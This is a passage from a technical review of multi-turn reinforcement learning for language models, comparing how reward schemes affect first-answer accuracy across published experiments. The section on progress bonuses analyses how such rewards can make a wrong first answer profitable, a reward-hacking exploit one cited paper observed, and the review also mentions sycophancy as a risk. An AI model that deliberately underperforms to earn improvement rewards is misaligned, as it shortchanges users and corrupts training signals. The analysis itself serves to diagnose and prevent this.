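### Paying less for later answers

The simplest way to restore the incentive is to multiply the reward for a later success by some g below 1. The gap becomes 1 − gq, which is 0.55 at g = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation raises it to about 2.1, close to the single-turn figure of 2.5. The discount also gives early and late successes different rewards, so only 7% of groups of eight would now have identical rewards and provide no training signal.

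Several methods use a rule like this. Liu, Wang and colleagues give a reward of γ^t for a success on turn t, and *WebSeer* (2025), which trains search agents, multiplies the score by α^T after T submissions. Liu, Song and colleagues use a gentler rule, 1/log2(t + 1), which gives 0.63 for a success on the second attempt and 0.32 on the eighth. Under this rule, with two turns and q = 0.9, the expected reward is 0.43 higher after a correct first answer than after a wrong one.

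Liu, Wang and colleagues also penalize repeated answers, which discourages the model from giving the same wrong answer twice. The penalty doesn't affect the comparison between a right first answer and a quick repair, because neither exchange contains a repetition.

With a shrinking reward, a successful repair gets half as much, which also weakens the training signal for the second answer. Discounting only the credit passed back to the first answer avoids this. The second answer then keeps its full r1, while the first gets r0 + g·r1, as in the group-turn rule above. For an exchange that stops at the first success, the gap for the first answer is again 1 − gq.

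*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) varied the discount, which sets how much credit passes from later attempts at a task back to earlier ones. An intermediate value such as 0.6 worked best on a box-pushing puzzle and a simulated shopping site, but the paper measured success within three attempts. A lower value would probably suit a developer who cares about the first attempt.

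### Why more accurate credit doesn't solve the problem

Much work since 2025 has addressed credit assignment for agents that take many turns. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes the usual complaint that a single reward at the end can give too much credit to the last step and too little to the earlier steps that made success possible.

Some methods estimate how much each turn changed the chance of success. *TRACE* (2026) adds rewards for turns that make useful progress in long tasks. *VETTA* (2026) trains a critic, an extra network that predicts future reward, with one output for whole turns and another for single tokens.

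Suppose such a method worked perfectly on the two-turn example. Before the first answer, the chance of success is 0.92. A right answer raises it to 1, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.9. The first answer would therefore get +0.08 for being right and −0.02 for being wrong, without the extreme swings between +0.29 and −3.39. With much less noise, training would need fewer samples to detect the difference between right and wrong first answers. But that difference would still be only 0.1, because the objective gives full reward for late success, so a wrong first answer lowers the expected reward only slightly.

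The methods that do change the incentive give the first answer its own reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes two of them. In MT-GRPO, early turns get their own reward plus part of the final outcome. In TARL, a language model judges each turn during training. Whether this judging helps the first answer depends on what the judge rewards. Rewarding correctness strengthens the first answer, but a judge that rewards useful progress may reward an informative mistake.

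*MURPHY* is designed to reward informative mistakes. It argues that a failed program can reveal the test case or runtime error that leads to the fix, so it shouldn't count as a complete failure. The method samples several programs, generates several repairs of each failed one, and passes the repairs' rewards back to it. One version, MARS, gives a failed program the score of its best repair. The other, MERS, averages the failed program's own score with the mean score of its repairs, which it can discount.

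The two versions differ greatly when the reward is either right or wrong. *MURPHY* generates eight repairs per failed program. If each repair works with probability q = 0.9, at least one almost certainly will, so under MARS a wrong first program gets practically the same reward as a right one. Even at q = 0.3, the difference is only 0.06. Under MERS without a discount, a wrong first program gets 0.45 on average at q = 0.9, which is 0.55 less than a right one.

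In *MURPHY*'s comparison, MERS did not produce better first answers than MARS, contrary to what one would expect from the reasoning above. With a 7-billion-parameter model, MARS scored 45.5% on first attempts at HumanEval and MERS 37.4%. With a smaller model, the two were within about two points of each other. *MURPHY* suggests that averaging dilutes the signal when few repairs score well. The gap between right and wrong first answers also matters only in groups that contain both. A weak model may fail on every first attempt, and MARS can then still favour the failures that led to better repairs.

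*MulFeRL* (2026) avoids most of these problems by updating on only one turn per question. It samples a group of first answers and asks for feedback only if the whole group has failed. If the first answers differ in reward, it trains on them and stops. With p = 0.2 and eight answers per group, 83% of groups would contain at least one right answer, so most updates would be ordinary single-turn updates with the full gap of 1.0. Feedback would be used in the other 17%, where the model would learn nothing from single-turn training. This seems sensible if the aim is better first answers, though the feedback-guided updates still train the model in a context that includes the feedback.

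A developer can also set g = 0 and score each answer separately, so that the first gets r0 and the second gets r1. A correct first answer then earns 1.0 more than a wrong one, however good the model is at repairs. Kumar and colleagues use only each turn's immediate reward in this way. Under this scheme, a wrong first answer earns no credit for leading to a better second one. That could matter for a coding agent that revises its drafts before the user sees them, but when the user reads the first answer straight away, it is hard to see why a mistake should earn credit for being easy to fix.

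### Rewards for improvement can make mistakes profitable

Some developers want to reward correction itself, so they add a progress bonus, a(r1 − r0), which is positive when the second answer is better than the first. Its effect depends on which answer gets the credit. If the developer adds the bonus to r0 + r1 and credits the whole sum to both answers, an exchange that goes from wrong to right receives 1 + a, and one that is right twice receives 2. If a is above 1, the model gets more reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times.

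The table gives the reward credited to the first answer under each scheme. The last column, which is derived, gives how much more reward a right first answer gets on average than a wrong one, assuming that q = 0.9 and that the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

| Scheme | Right, right | Wrong, right | Right, wrong | Wrong, wrong | Value of being right at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
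| Single-turn training | 1 (one answer) | 0 (one answer) | 1 (one answer) | 0 (one answer) | 1.0 |
| Final answer's reward, spread over both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stop at first success, pay 1 | 1 (stops) | 1 | cannot occur | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stop at first success, late success pays g | 1 (stops) | g | cannot occur | 0 | 1 − 0.9g |
| Always two answers, r0 + r1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Separate reward per turn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
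| Improvement only, r1 − r0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| r0 + r1 + a(r1 − r0) | 2 | 1 + a | 1 − a | 0 | 1.1 − 0.9a |

A negative number in the last column means the model earns more by getting the first answer wrong. For the progress bonus, this happens on average only when a exceeds 2/q − 1, about 1.22 here, because some repairs fail. A model that seldom repairs its mistakes has less to gain from making them, so the same bonus can be harmless early in training and become harmful as the model gets better at repairs.

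In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models of around a billion parameters with the reward (r1 − r0) + γ·r0, where r0 and r1 are the scores of the first and second answers. They credited the total to both answers. With γ = 0, the reward measures only improvement, and training often lowered the first answer's score. With γ = 1, the reward reduces to r1, and the models didn't learn to correct themselves. With γ = 2, the reward is r0 + r1, but training was unstable, which Cho and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about which answer had earned the reward.

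They settled on γ = 0.5. With a right-or-wrong reward, this still gives 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and only 0.5 for two right answers. At q = 0.9, a wrong first answer would get more reward on average than a right one. Their models were much worse at repairs than that. On one set of programming problems, a trained model repaired about 20% of its wrong first answers and spoiled 4% of its right ones. At those rates, a right first answer gets 0.46 on average and a wrong one 0.20, so the reward still favors right first answers. (Their actual reward was the fraction of tests passed, which complicates the arithmetic.) With a stronger model or more helpful feedback, the same formula could favor wrong first answers.

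Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* that they observed the exploit in their own code. In their method, the model answers, argues against its answer, judges that argument and then gives a final answer. They assign a single total reward to the first and final answers together. To guard against the exploit, they add a reward of 1 for a correct first answer to the rewards of 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct judgment.

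The reward for the final answer doubles if both the first answer and the opposing argument's answer were wrong. With a correct ruling, being right twice therefore earns 2.4 and going from wrong to right earns either 1.4 or 2.4, so getting the first answer wrong never increases the total. Abbasloo and Cheng also checked that first-answer accuracy didn't fall during training, which is worth checking whenever training rewards improvement.

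Kumar and colleagues credit the bonus only to the second answer, with a = 10, which removes the incentive altogether. The second answer's weight becomes (1 + a)r1 − a·r0. Since r0 is fixed by then, the last term averages out of the gradient as before, and the bonus in effect multiplies the second answer's reward by 11. The first answer still gets r0 alone, although spillover from the second answer may be larger.

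Training can even pass credit for improvement back to the first answer safely. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt by its improvement over the previous one, but it counts the score before the first attempt as zero, so the first attempt earns its full r0. If a fraction γ of the later improvement passes back, the first answer gets r0 + γ(r1 − r0), ignoring any discounting within an attempt. Being right twice earns 1, and going from wrong to right earns γ. Being right at first is therefore worth 1 − γq, the same as with a discounted late success.

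## What ordinary multi-turn training does to the first answer

Several research groups have trained one copy of a model on single answers and another on multi-turn exchanges with feedback, then compared the two models' first answers. In most cases, both kinds of training improved first answers by similar amounts. Multi-turn training had a much clearer advantage on later answers.

The table lists five of these experiments, four of which earlier sections discussed. The fifth, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), trained larger models than the other four. In all five, the exchange normally ended at the first right answer, so the models saw feedback only after mistakes.

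| Experiment | Model | Feedback | Reward for a late success | First answers, compared with single-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | "Wrong", plus the number of attempts left | Full | 45.6% against 42.3% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | "Try again" | Shrinks each turn | Better at the best checkpoints, similar over the whole run |
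| Liu, Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | "Incorrect", plus a request to try again | Full in two schemes, shrinking in one | Worse, but nearly level with the shrinking reward |
| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Critique from a much larger model | Full | Level on most tasks, far better on one |
| Klissarov and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | Critique from a copy of the model that sees the solution | Full | Level |

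### Two small gains

Chung and colleagues trained on 8,000 mathematics questions with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that gets its baseline from a critic, then tested both models on five sets of mathematics problems. The 3.3-point lead in the table is an average that counts each set equally.

The multi-attempt model's lead comes from two small contest sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The results for each set are from a slightly different evaluation, in which the multi-attempt model scored 45.4% overall and the single-turn model 43.5%. On AIME 2024, the multi-attempt model scored 20.0% and the single-turn model 13.3%, a difference of six problems against four. On AMC 2023, the scores were 65.0% and 55.0%. The two models tied on Minerva Math, and the single-turn model was ahead on MATH500 (75.4% against 73.4%) and OlympiadBench (37.5% against 33.9%).

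In their usual versions, the five sets contain 1,517 problems. Counted by problem, the multi-attempt model solved about 724 and the single-turn model about 752, which puts the single-turn model ahead instead. The gap is 1.8 points, about one standard error for an unpaired comparison, so the result is best read as a tie.

Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics for 200 steps, also with PPO, allowing one, five or ten turns per exchange. They tested 21 checkpoints, or copies of the model saved during training. When they compared the best checkpoint from each run, the models trained on five or ten turns did better than the one-turn model even with a single attempt. But across all the checkpoints, the three runs did about equally well on one attempt, and multi-turn training showed an advantage only when the test allowed more attempts.

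Picking the best checkpoint inflates every run's score, so it isn't obviously unfair to single-turn training, but it makes the comparison depend on one favorable checkpoint per run. The tests also seem to have been small. Seven of the paper's nine test scores for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per test. With that many questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 4 points. The comparison over all checkpoints is more trustworthy, and it shows no clear difference in first answers.

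### A loss on school word problems

Liu, Song and colleagues at Tencent trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. After a wrong answer, they told the model that its response was incorrect or in the wrong format, and to reflect and try again.

One study compared three multi-turn training schemes. Two gave full reward for a right answer on any turn, but one updated the model on all its answers and the other only on the last. Both produced clearly worse first answers than single-turn training did. The third scheme updated the model on all its answers but gave less reward for right answers on later turns, and its first answers were nearly as good as those from single-turn training.

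The paper shows the gaps only as curves, without giving their size, but its single-turn runs give some idea of how much results vary by chance. With one turn per exchange, the three schemes are identical, so these three runs are repeats of the same experiment. Averaged over training, two of them differed by about two problems out of 1,319, or less than 0.2 points. A gap that is obvious on the chart is unlikely to be luck. However, the overall comparison averages accuracy over every training step, so a model that learned more slowly would score worse even if it ended up just as good.

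After either kind of training, the models solved about the same share of problems within eight turns, but the multi-turn models solved fewer on the first turn. This suggests that multi-turn training moved some successes from first answers to later repairs, as one would expect when a late success earns full reward. Liu, Song and colleagues conclude that multi-turn training with such basic feedback helps little.

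### Ties, with one enormous exception

Song and colleagues give the most complete numbers because they report both answers on several kinds of task. Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as the model being trained, provided feedback in critiques of up to 200 words. The table shows accuracy at the last checkpoint, except for LitBench, a story-writing test scored from 1 to 10. DAPO and DeepMath are the sets of math problems used for training.

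| Task | Untrained, first answer | Single-turn training, first answer | Multi-turn training, first answer | Multi-turn training, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.636 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.836 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.692 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.741 |
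| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.142 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.133 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.02 |

On MATH500, multi-turn training on the DAPO problems raised first-attempt accuracy from 37.6% to 52.3%, and single-turn training raised it to 52.6%. Song and colleagues summarize this as little gain on the first turn, which is true only in comparison with single-turn training. A developer who compared a multi-turn run only with the original model would see a gain of nearly 15 points and might credit the feedback, but training without feedback produced just as large a gain.

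Most of the differences between the two kinds of training are too small to interpret. Each puzzle test had 200 questions, so the 2.1-point gap on Knights and Knaves is less than half its standard error if the runs are independent. The larger of the two AIME gaps is a single problem. Multi-turn training did worse on LitBench but better on WritingBench, a broader writing test, where it scored 6.29 against 5.92. But the gap of more than 80 points on Binary Matrix is much too large to come from the choice of test questions.

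Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on Omni-MATH and tested it on 500 held-out problems. They also found that single-turn reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on worked solutions each improved first answers as much as multi-turn training did. The multi-turn model then took a lead that grew with each round of feedback.

### Repair improves much more

In Chung and colleagues' experiment, a second attempt raised the multi-attempt model's average from 45.6% to 52.5%, but the single-turn model's only from 42.3% to 43.2%. If first answers stayed the same in both tests, the multi-attempt model repaired about 13% of its mistakes and the single-turn model less than 2%. The true repair rates could be higher, because a model may give riskier first answers when it is allowed two attempts.

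Single-turn training can make a model worse at trying again because it concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that after single-turn reinforcement learning, the share of distinct answers over repeated attempts fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

They explain this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical:

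C = Σ q(y)²,

where q(y) is the probability of answer y. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time, then C is at least 0.81. They also prove that C ≥ exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. As the distribution narrows, repetition becomes unavoidable unless the model changes its behavior in response to feedback. The same narrowing helps first answers when the favored answer is right.

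*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison with the same 3-billion-parameter model and with Llama-3.1-8B. Single-turn training mainly raised first-turn accuracy. After single-turn PPO, the smaller model could hardly correct itself on MATH500. It solved 51.2% of the problems within five turns, compared with 56.4% after "try again" training.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate this advantage. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the five-turn scores were 45.1% and 71.2%. Mu and colleagues found that "try again" training discourages repeating an answer so strongly that models start guessing by elimination. With four options, elimination alone always succeeds by the fourth turn, so 71.2% is weak evidence of scientific reasoning.

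Multi-turn training doesn't always raise the recovery rate much, either. In the MATH500 results from Song and colleagues, the untrained model improved from 37.6% on the first answer to 58.3% on the second. If it kept all its right answers, it repaired 33% of its mistakes. The same calculation gives 35% after multi-turn training on DAPO. The problems the trained model still got wrong on its first answer were probably harder, so its skill at repair may have improved more than the recovery rate did.

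The strongest evidence that repair is a general skill comes from Klissarov and colleagues, who also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on a private set of mathematics problems. They then tested it with a teacher's feedback on coloured-grid puzzles, competitive programming and language puzzles. It averaged 38.9%, compared with 31.9% for both the untrained model and one with single-turn training. The teacher was a model with access to the solution, but in the researchers' checks it revealed the answer in only about 0.3% of cases.

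The benefit extended to tasks without a teacher. Across ten other multi-turn tasks, including Wordle, poker and maze solving, the model averaged 51.7% after multi-turn training, compared with 46.9% for the untrained model and 46.5% after single-turn training. However, the multi-turn model did worse than the untrained one at editing code and at a word-chain game.

Klissarov and colleagues also trained a student model to predict the teacher's critiques. The teacher had the solution when it wrote them, but the student had only the conversation, so it had to learn to find the error itself. At test time, the student answered, criticized its own answer and revised it. Surprisingly, it did better this way than a model that received critiques from the teacher, even though the teacher had the solution.

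This is a gain over successive rounds of revision, not in the first answer. A developer could run those rounds before showing the user anything, at the cost of more computation. (Song and colleagues predict critiques for a different purpose, to improve the first answer directly.)

These recovery results don't measure how the models respond when someone objects to a right answer, which almost never happened in training. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when the users are wrong.

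### Why the experiments disagree about first answers

The reward for late answers is the best-supported explanation for the loss on GSM8K. Two of the schemes that Liu, Song and colleagues tested differ only in whether they reduce the reward for a late success, and the gap in first answers was smaller with the reduction. This comparison tests the explanation directly, but only on one small model and one set of problems.

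It also explains much of the difference between their result and that of Liu, Wang and colleagues, who used the same model and almost the same feedback. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave smaller rewards for later answers, and across all their checkpoints, first answers were about as good as after single-turn training. With a shrinking reward, the results of the two experiments nearly agree. The experiments still differ in other ways, including the training problems and the algorithm.

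Full reward for late successes didn't harm first answers in every experiment, though. The incentive to get the first answer right, 1 − gq, depends on how often the model repairs its mistakes. In the experiment by Chung and colleagues, the chance of repair, q, was about 0.13 per retry. Even with full reward (g = 1), most of the incentive would remain, so a tie is not surprising.

Song and colleagues' puzzle results are harder to explain this way. Again assuming that right answers stayed right, the trained model repaired about 44% of its mistakes on Knights and Knaves and 73% on Shortest Path. The incentive to get the first answer right should therefore have been much weaker than in single-turn training, yet first answers were just as good. Spillover from training on the second answers, or something else, may have compensated, but no one has isolated the cause.

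GRPO may have contributed to the drop on GSM8K. If 95% of exchanges eventually succeeded, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain only successes and provide no signal. PPO doesn't compare answers within a group, so it would be less affected. This explanation is an inference from how the algorithms work, since neither team tried both.

Liu, Song and colleagues got better results from training on every answer in an exchange, but Mu and colleagues got better results from training on only the last. Their method collects exchanges once and then fine-tunes on them, weighting each one by exp(R/β), where R is its total reward and β is a constant. These weights are always positive, so training on every answer can only make the wrong first answers more likely. GRPO also penalizes wrong first answers when the exchange fails, which could explain the different results.

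#### More informative feedback

The amount of information in the feedback doesn't explain the disagreement. When the feedback was little more than "try again", results ranged from a small gain to a clear loss, while detailed critiques produced mostly ties.

The type of feedback may still matter within an experiment. On Knights and Knaves, critiques improved first answers little more than verdicts did, but on MATH500, Song and colleagues found that critiques led to better answers than verdicts did on both turns. Some of the information in the critiques therefore seems to have helped with first answers on MATH500, but not enough to beat training without feedback by a clear margin.

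#### Single-turn training that gets stuck

This is the most plausible explanation for Binary Matrix, a puzzle in which the model must give the distance from each cell in a small grid of ones and zeros to the nearest zero. The untrained model succeeded once in a thousand tries. Song and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 32 puzzles per training step. At that success rate, about 77% of steps would contain no right answer, so single-turn training would have had almost nothing to learn from at the start.

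Even after a critique, the untrained model's second answers were also right only once in a thousand tries, so at first a second attempt would have done little more than double the number of chances. Perhaps a few early successes taught the model to use critiques, which made further successes more common, and the method it learned then carried over to first answers. This would fit the final scores of 0.950 and 0.978, but it is a guess. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show whether the single-turn run was unlucky.

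In another puzzle, Shortest Path, the model must either find a route through a grid or answer "infeasible". Song and colleagues found that single-turn training taught the model to answer "infeasible" every time. They say that feedback was critical for escaping this habit, and after multi-turn training the second answers were right 83.6% of the time. But the first answers scored 0.384, almost the same as the 0.385 from single-turn training.

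One possible reason is that the multi-turn model also began by answering "infeasible" and looked for a route only after the critique. About 40% of the cells in these grids are blocked, so plausibly about 38% of the puzzles have no route. If the model did this, feedback improved its second answer but not its first. Reading a few dozen first answers would show whether it did.

#### More practice in the multi-turn runs

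A multi-turn run usually generates more answers than a single-turn run on the same questions. Chung and colleagues trained both of their models on 1.28 million samples, but each sample in the multi-attempt run could contain up to five answers. At the success rates in their tests, a sample would contain about two answers on average. Liu, Wang and colleagues used the same number of training steps for all their runs, although exchanges in the multi-turn runs could be five or ten times as long.

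This extra practice might account for small gains in first answers, but the experiments don't test that. A fair comparison would let the single-turn run generate as many tokens as the multi-turn run. Extra practice can't explain the loss on GSM8K, where the multi-turn models also had more attempts but gave worse first answers.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and all of them are old by the standards of late 2026. The direct comparisons of first answers used models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a commercial product, but its reported gains are mainly in multi-turn performance. A stronger model might start with better first answers but also make better use of feedback, which would weaken the incentive to get the first answer right.

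Two later studies fine-tuned models on multi-turn conversations in general, not just corrections. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B to use software tools, one on single-turn examples and one on multi-turn examples. The multi-turn examples barely raised single-turn scores and lowered multi-turn scores. The single-turn examples raised single-turn scores and left multi-turn scores largely intact.

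In *TurnWise* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on synthetic conversations improved multi-turn chat but lowered single-turn scores for instruction following and general knowledge. Preference tuning, which trains a model to favor the better of two replies, also improved multi-turn chat and left single-turn ability mostly unchanged.

The most relevant newer experiment is *MusaCoder* (2026), which trained Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics processors. The models had up to three turns, with compiler errors and test results as feedback. After supervised fine-tuning, they went through single-turn and then multi-turn reinforcement learning.

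The multi-turn stage's reward gives special weight to the first turn, and only the first answer's tokens enter the update. The model still writes later answers, but they affect training only through the reward, so any benefit from them can't be spillover from training on repairs.

*MusaCoder* reports the average accuracy of eight separate single attempts, which directly measures first-attempt accuracy. The table shows the larger model's results with parts of the training removed.

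| Training of the 27-billion-parameter model | First-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.40% |
| Full reinforcement learning | 88.60% |
| Without the single-turn stage | 84.25% |
| Without the reward that favors the first turn | 83.50% |

Removing the special reward lowered the score by 5.1 points, which supports the view that multi-turn training needs to reward the first answer explicitly. The scores cover 250 tasks with eight attempts each, so the drop is probably larger than sampling noise, although training runs can also differ by chance.

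The run without the single-turn stage started from the fine-tuned model and still gained 4.85 points. Multi-turn training of this kind can therefore improve first answers on its own, even in a fairly recent model. It is unclear whether it does so better than single-turn training, because the comparison includes no model whose only reinforcement learning was single-turn.

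## What training for self-correction does to the first answer

In most of the multi-turn experiments above, a request to try again meant that the first answer was wrong. In self-correction, the second prompt is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to judge whether to change its answer.

### Prompting without training

Early work tried to get self-correction from a prompt alone, and several papers reported large gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on the answer key, which researchers had used to stop the model from revising answers that were already right. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K word problems. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of review and 74.7% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common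 sense, a single review cut accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 95.5% to 91.5% on 200 word problems.

Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it should use all of them. Revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirement into the first prompt, the first answer covered 81.8%, and revision lowered the figure to 75.1%. Much better second answers are therefore a reason to check whether the second prompt contains an instruction that the first one lacks.

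The blanket claim in the paper's title is now out of date. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to review their answers. Pooled across models, the review improved results on every benchmark. The largest gains were on SAT problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Checking an answer to such a problem is much easier than finding one. Mistral Large went from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

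On harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the models changed up to 13.25% of all answers from right to wrong, and the gains were smaller. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, improved only from 80.9% to 82.3% on open-ended reasoning questions. It is unclear whether newer models do better because their developers trained them to check their work or because they are more capable in general.

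### Fine-tuning on corrected answers

Kumar and colleagues, whose figures on recovery and harm appeared earlier, ran the standard experiment on training for self-correction. They began with supervised fine-tuning. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered each MATH problem twice, and every first answer was followed by a prompt that began "There might be an error in the solution above".

They turned the results into training data in two ways. For STaR, they kept only the exchanges that went from wrong to right, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process three times. For Pair-SFT, they created artificial exchanges by joining a wrong answer to a right answer to the same problem. They also tried a version of each method with extra exchanges in which both answers were right. The table shows the results on 500 problems for these methods and two kinds of reinforcement learning. The last two columns are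 shares of all the problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right exchanges | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right exchanges | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 61.8% | 59.4% | not reported | not reported |
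| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When asked to review its answers, the untrained model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones. Training with STaR raised that share slightly. Every exchange in STaR's data turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the model saw no examples of leaving a right answer alone. Adding such examples nearly stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it also halved the number of wrong answers it corrected. With the same addition to Pair-SFT, none of the 500 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

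Kumar and colleagues call this behavior collapse, meaning that the model learns to give a good first answer and then repeat it with few or no changes. Pair-SFT also had the mismatch described earlier, because the mistakes in its data came from the original model rather than from the model as it changed during training. Training on the model's own fresh answers removes the mismatch but doesn't prevent the collapse.

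Fine-tuning barely improved first answers. The best result, 55.4%, is 2.8 points above the model before fine-tuning, which is not much more than the standard error of a paired comparison on 500 problems. Fine-tuning also didn't harm first answers as one would expect if it had trained the model to produce the wrong ones, so the loss probably covered only the second answers.

### The two stages of SCoRe

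Kumar and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning on the model's own exchanges, updating only on second answers. Both answers became more accurate during training, but the gap between them didn't grow. This was another collapse, since the model soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

Their solution, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has two stages. In the first, training maximizes

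r1 − β2 × KL(π(· | x0) ‖ πref(· | x0)),

where πref is the original model. The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of first answers has moved away from the original one. The penalty weight β2 is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code, compared with 0.01 for the usual penalty that keeps all replies close to the original model. This stage therefore tries to stop first answers from changing, even for the better, so that the model can raise r1 only by learning to revise.

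The second stage drops the strict penalty and trains both answers with the scheme described earlier, in which each answer receives its own reward and only the second receives the bonus for improvement. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues report that the model still collapsed when they passed 80% of the second answer's reward back to the first and used a smaller bonus.

### What happened to the first answers

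On MATH, SCoRe raised first-answer accuracy from 52.6% to 60.0%, while single-turn training reached 61.8%. The 1.8-point difference is nine problems out of 500, too few to show that single-turn training is better. But there is no sign that self-correction training improves first answers more than single-turn training does.

SCoRe's advantage is in its second answers, where it scored 64.4%, compared with 59.4% for the single-turn model. The single-turn model lost 2.4 points when asked to review its work, which fits Liu, Wang and colleagues' description of such models as "effective solvers but poor revisers".

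The results of removing parts of SCoRe support the same conclusion. Second answers got somewhat worse each time, while first answers hardly changed. Without the first training stage, accuracy was 59.2% on first answers and 61.4% on second answers. Without the improvement bonus, the figures were 60.0% and 62.6%.

For code, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and tested it on the 164 problems of HumanEval. After training, first-answer accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% (88 problems) to 52.4% (86), while second-answer accuracy rose from 56.7% (93) to 64.6% (106). In its second answers, the trained model fixed 25 programs that had been wrong and broke five that had been correct.

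It isn't clear why first answers improved in mathematics but not in code. The code run had half as many training steps and a stronger penalty on changing first answers. It also used different collections, with different prompts, for training and testing. A single-turn run on MBPP would have shown whether first answers could improve at all in this setting, but the comparison with single-turn training covers only mathematics.

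### Why the two answers improve together

Kumar and colleagues note that a model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to revise or by giving its best answer first and keeping it. The set-up suggests a simple reason why keeping the first answer is so hard to beat, though none of these experiments tests it directly.

Suppose that on some kind of question, a model's favorite answer is right 50% of the time, its second choice 30% and its third choice 20%. Its best first answer is its favorite. Now it sees that answer again, with a prompt that would have followed any answer. It has learned nothing new about the question, so its favorite is still right 50% of the time. If it switches to its second choice, its accuracy drops to 30%. In symbols, for any possible answer a,

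P(a is correct | x0, y0, c0) = P(a is correct | x0),

because y0 came from the model's own reading of x0 plus chance, and c0 is always the same. The best second answer is then also the best first answer, and a perfectly trained model would show no gain between them.

If the second prompt appears only after wrong answers, the model can rule out its first choice. Its second choice is right in 30 of the 50 remaining cases, so accuracy rises from 50% to 80% after two attempts. If the model had given its second choice first, it would have got those 30 cases right but missed the 50 that its first choice gets right. With informative feedback, the best second answer can therefore differ from the best first answer, and training on one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

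The argument also helps explain why first answers improved when the updates covered only second answers. Each rewarded second answer was a complete solution to the original problem, written with little information beyond the problem itself. An update that makes this solution more likely after the second prompt will probably also make it more likely as a first answer.

The model's starting point also favored collapse. The untrained model lost 11.2 points by reviewing its answers, so it could recover the full loss just by repeating its first answer. Learning when to revise is much harder and would have added little more at that stage.

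Real models sometimes improve their answers on a second attempt, as SCoRe's 4.4-point gain and the SAT results show. The argument assumes that the model has already made full use of what it knows, but a second attempt gives it more computation and some written work to check. On SAT problems, checking an assignment is far easier than finding one. A developer could give the model the same opportunity by letting it reason for longer before it replies, and the gain would then appear in the first answer.

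### Replications with other models

*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compares its own version of SCoRe with single-turn training and with plain two-turn training, which rewards two answers without SCoRe's special measures. It also tests its own method, PAG, in which the model checks its first answer and writes another only if it labels the first wrong. The table gives MATH500 scores for the first two models and, for the third, the average score across four sets of mathematics problems. Each score averages 32 samples per question.

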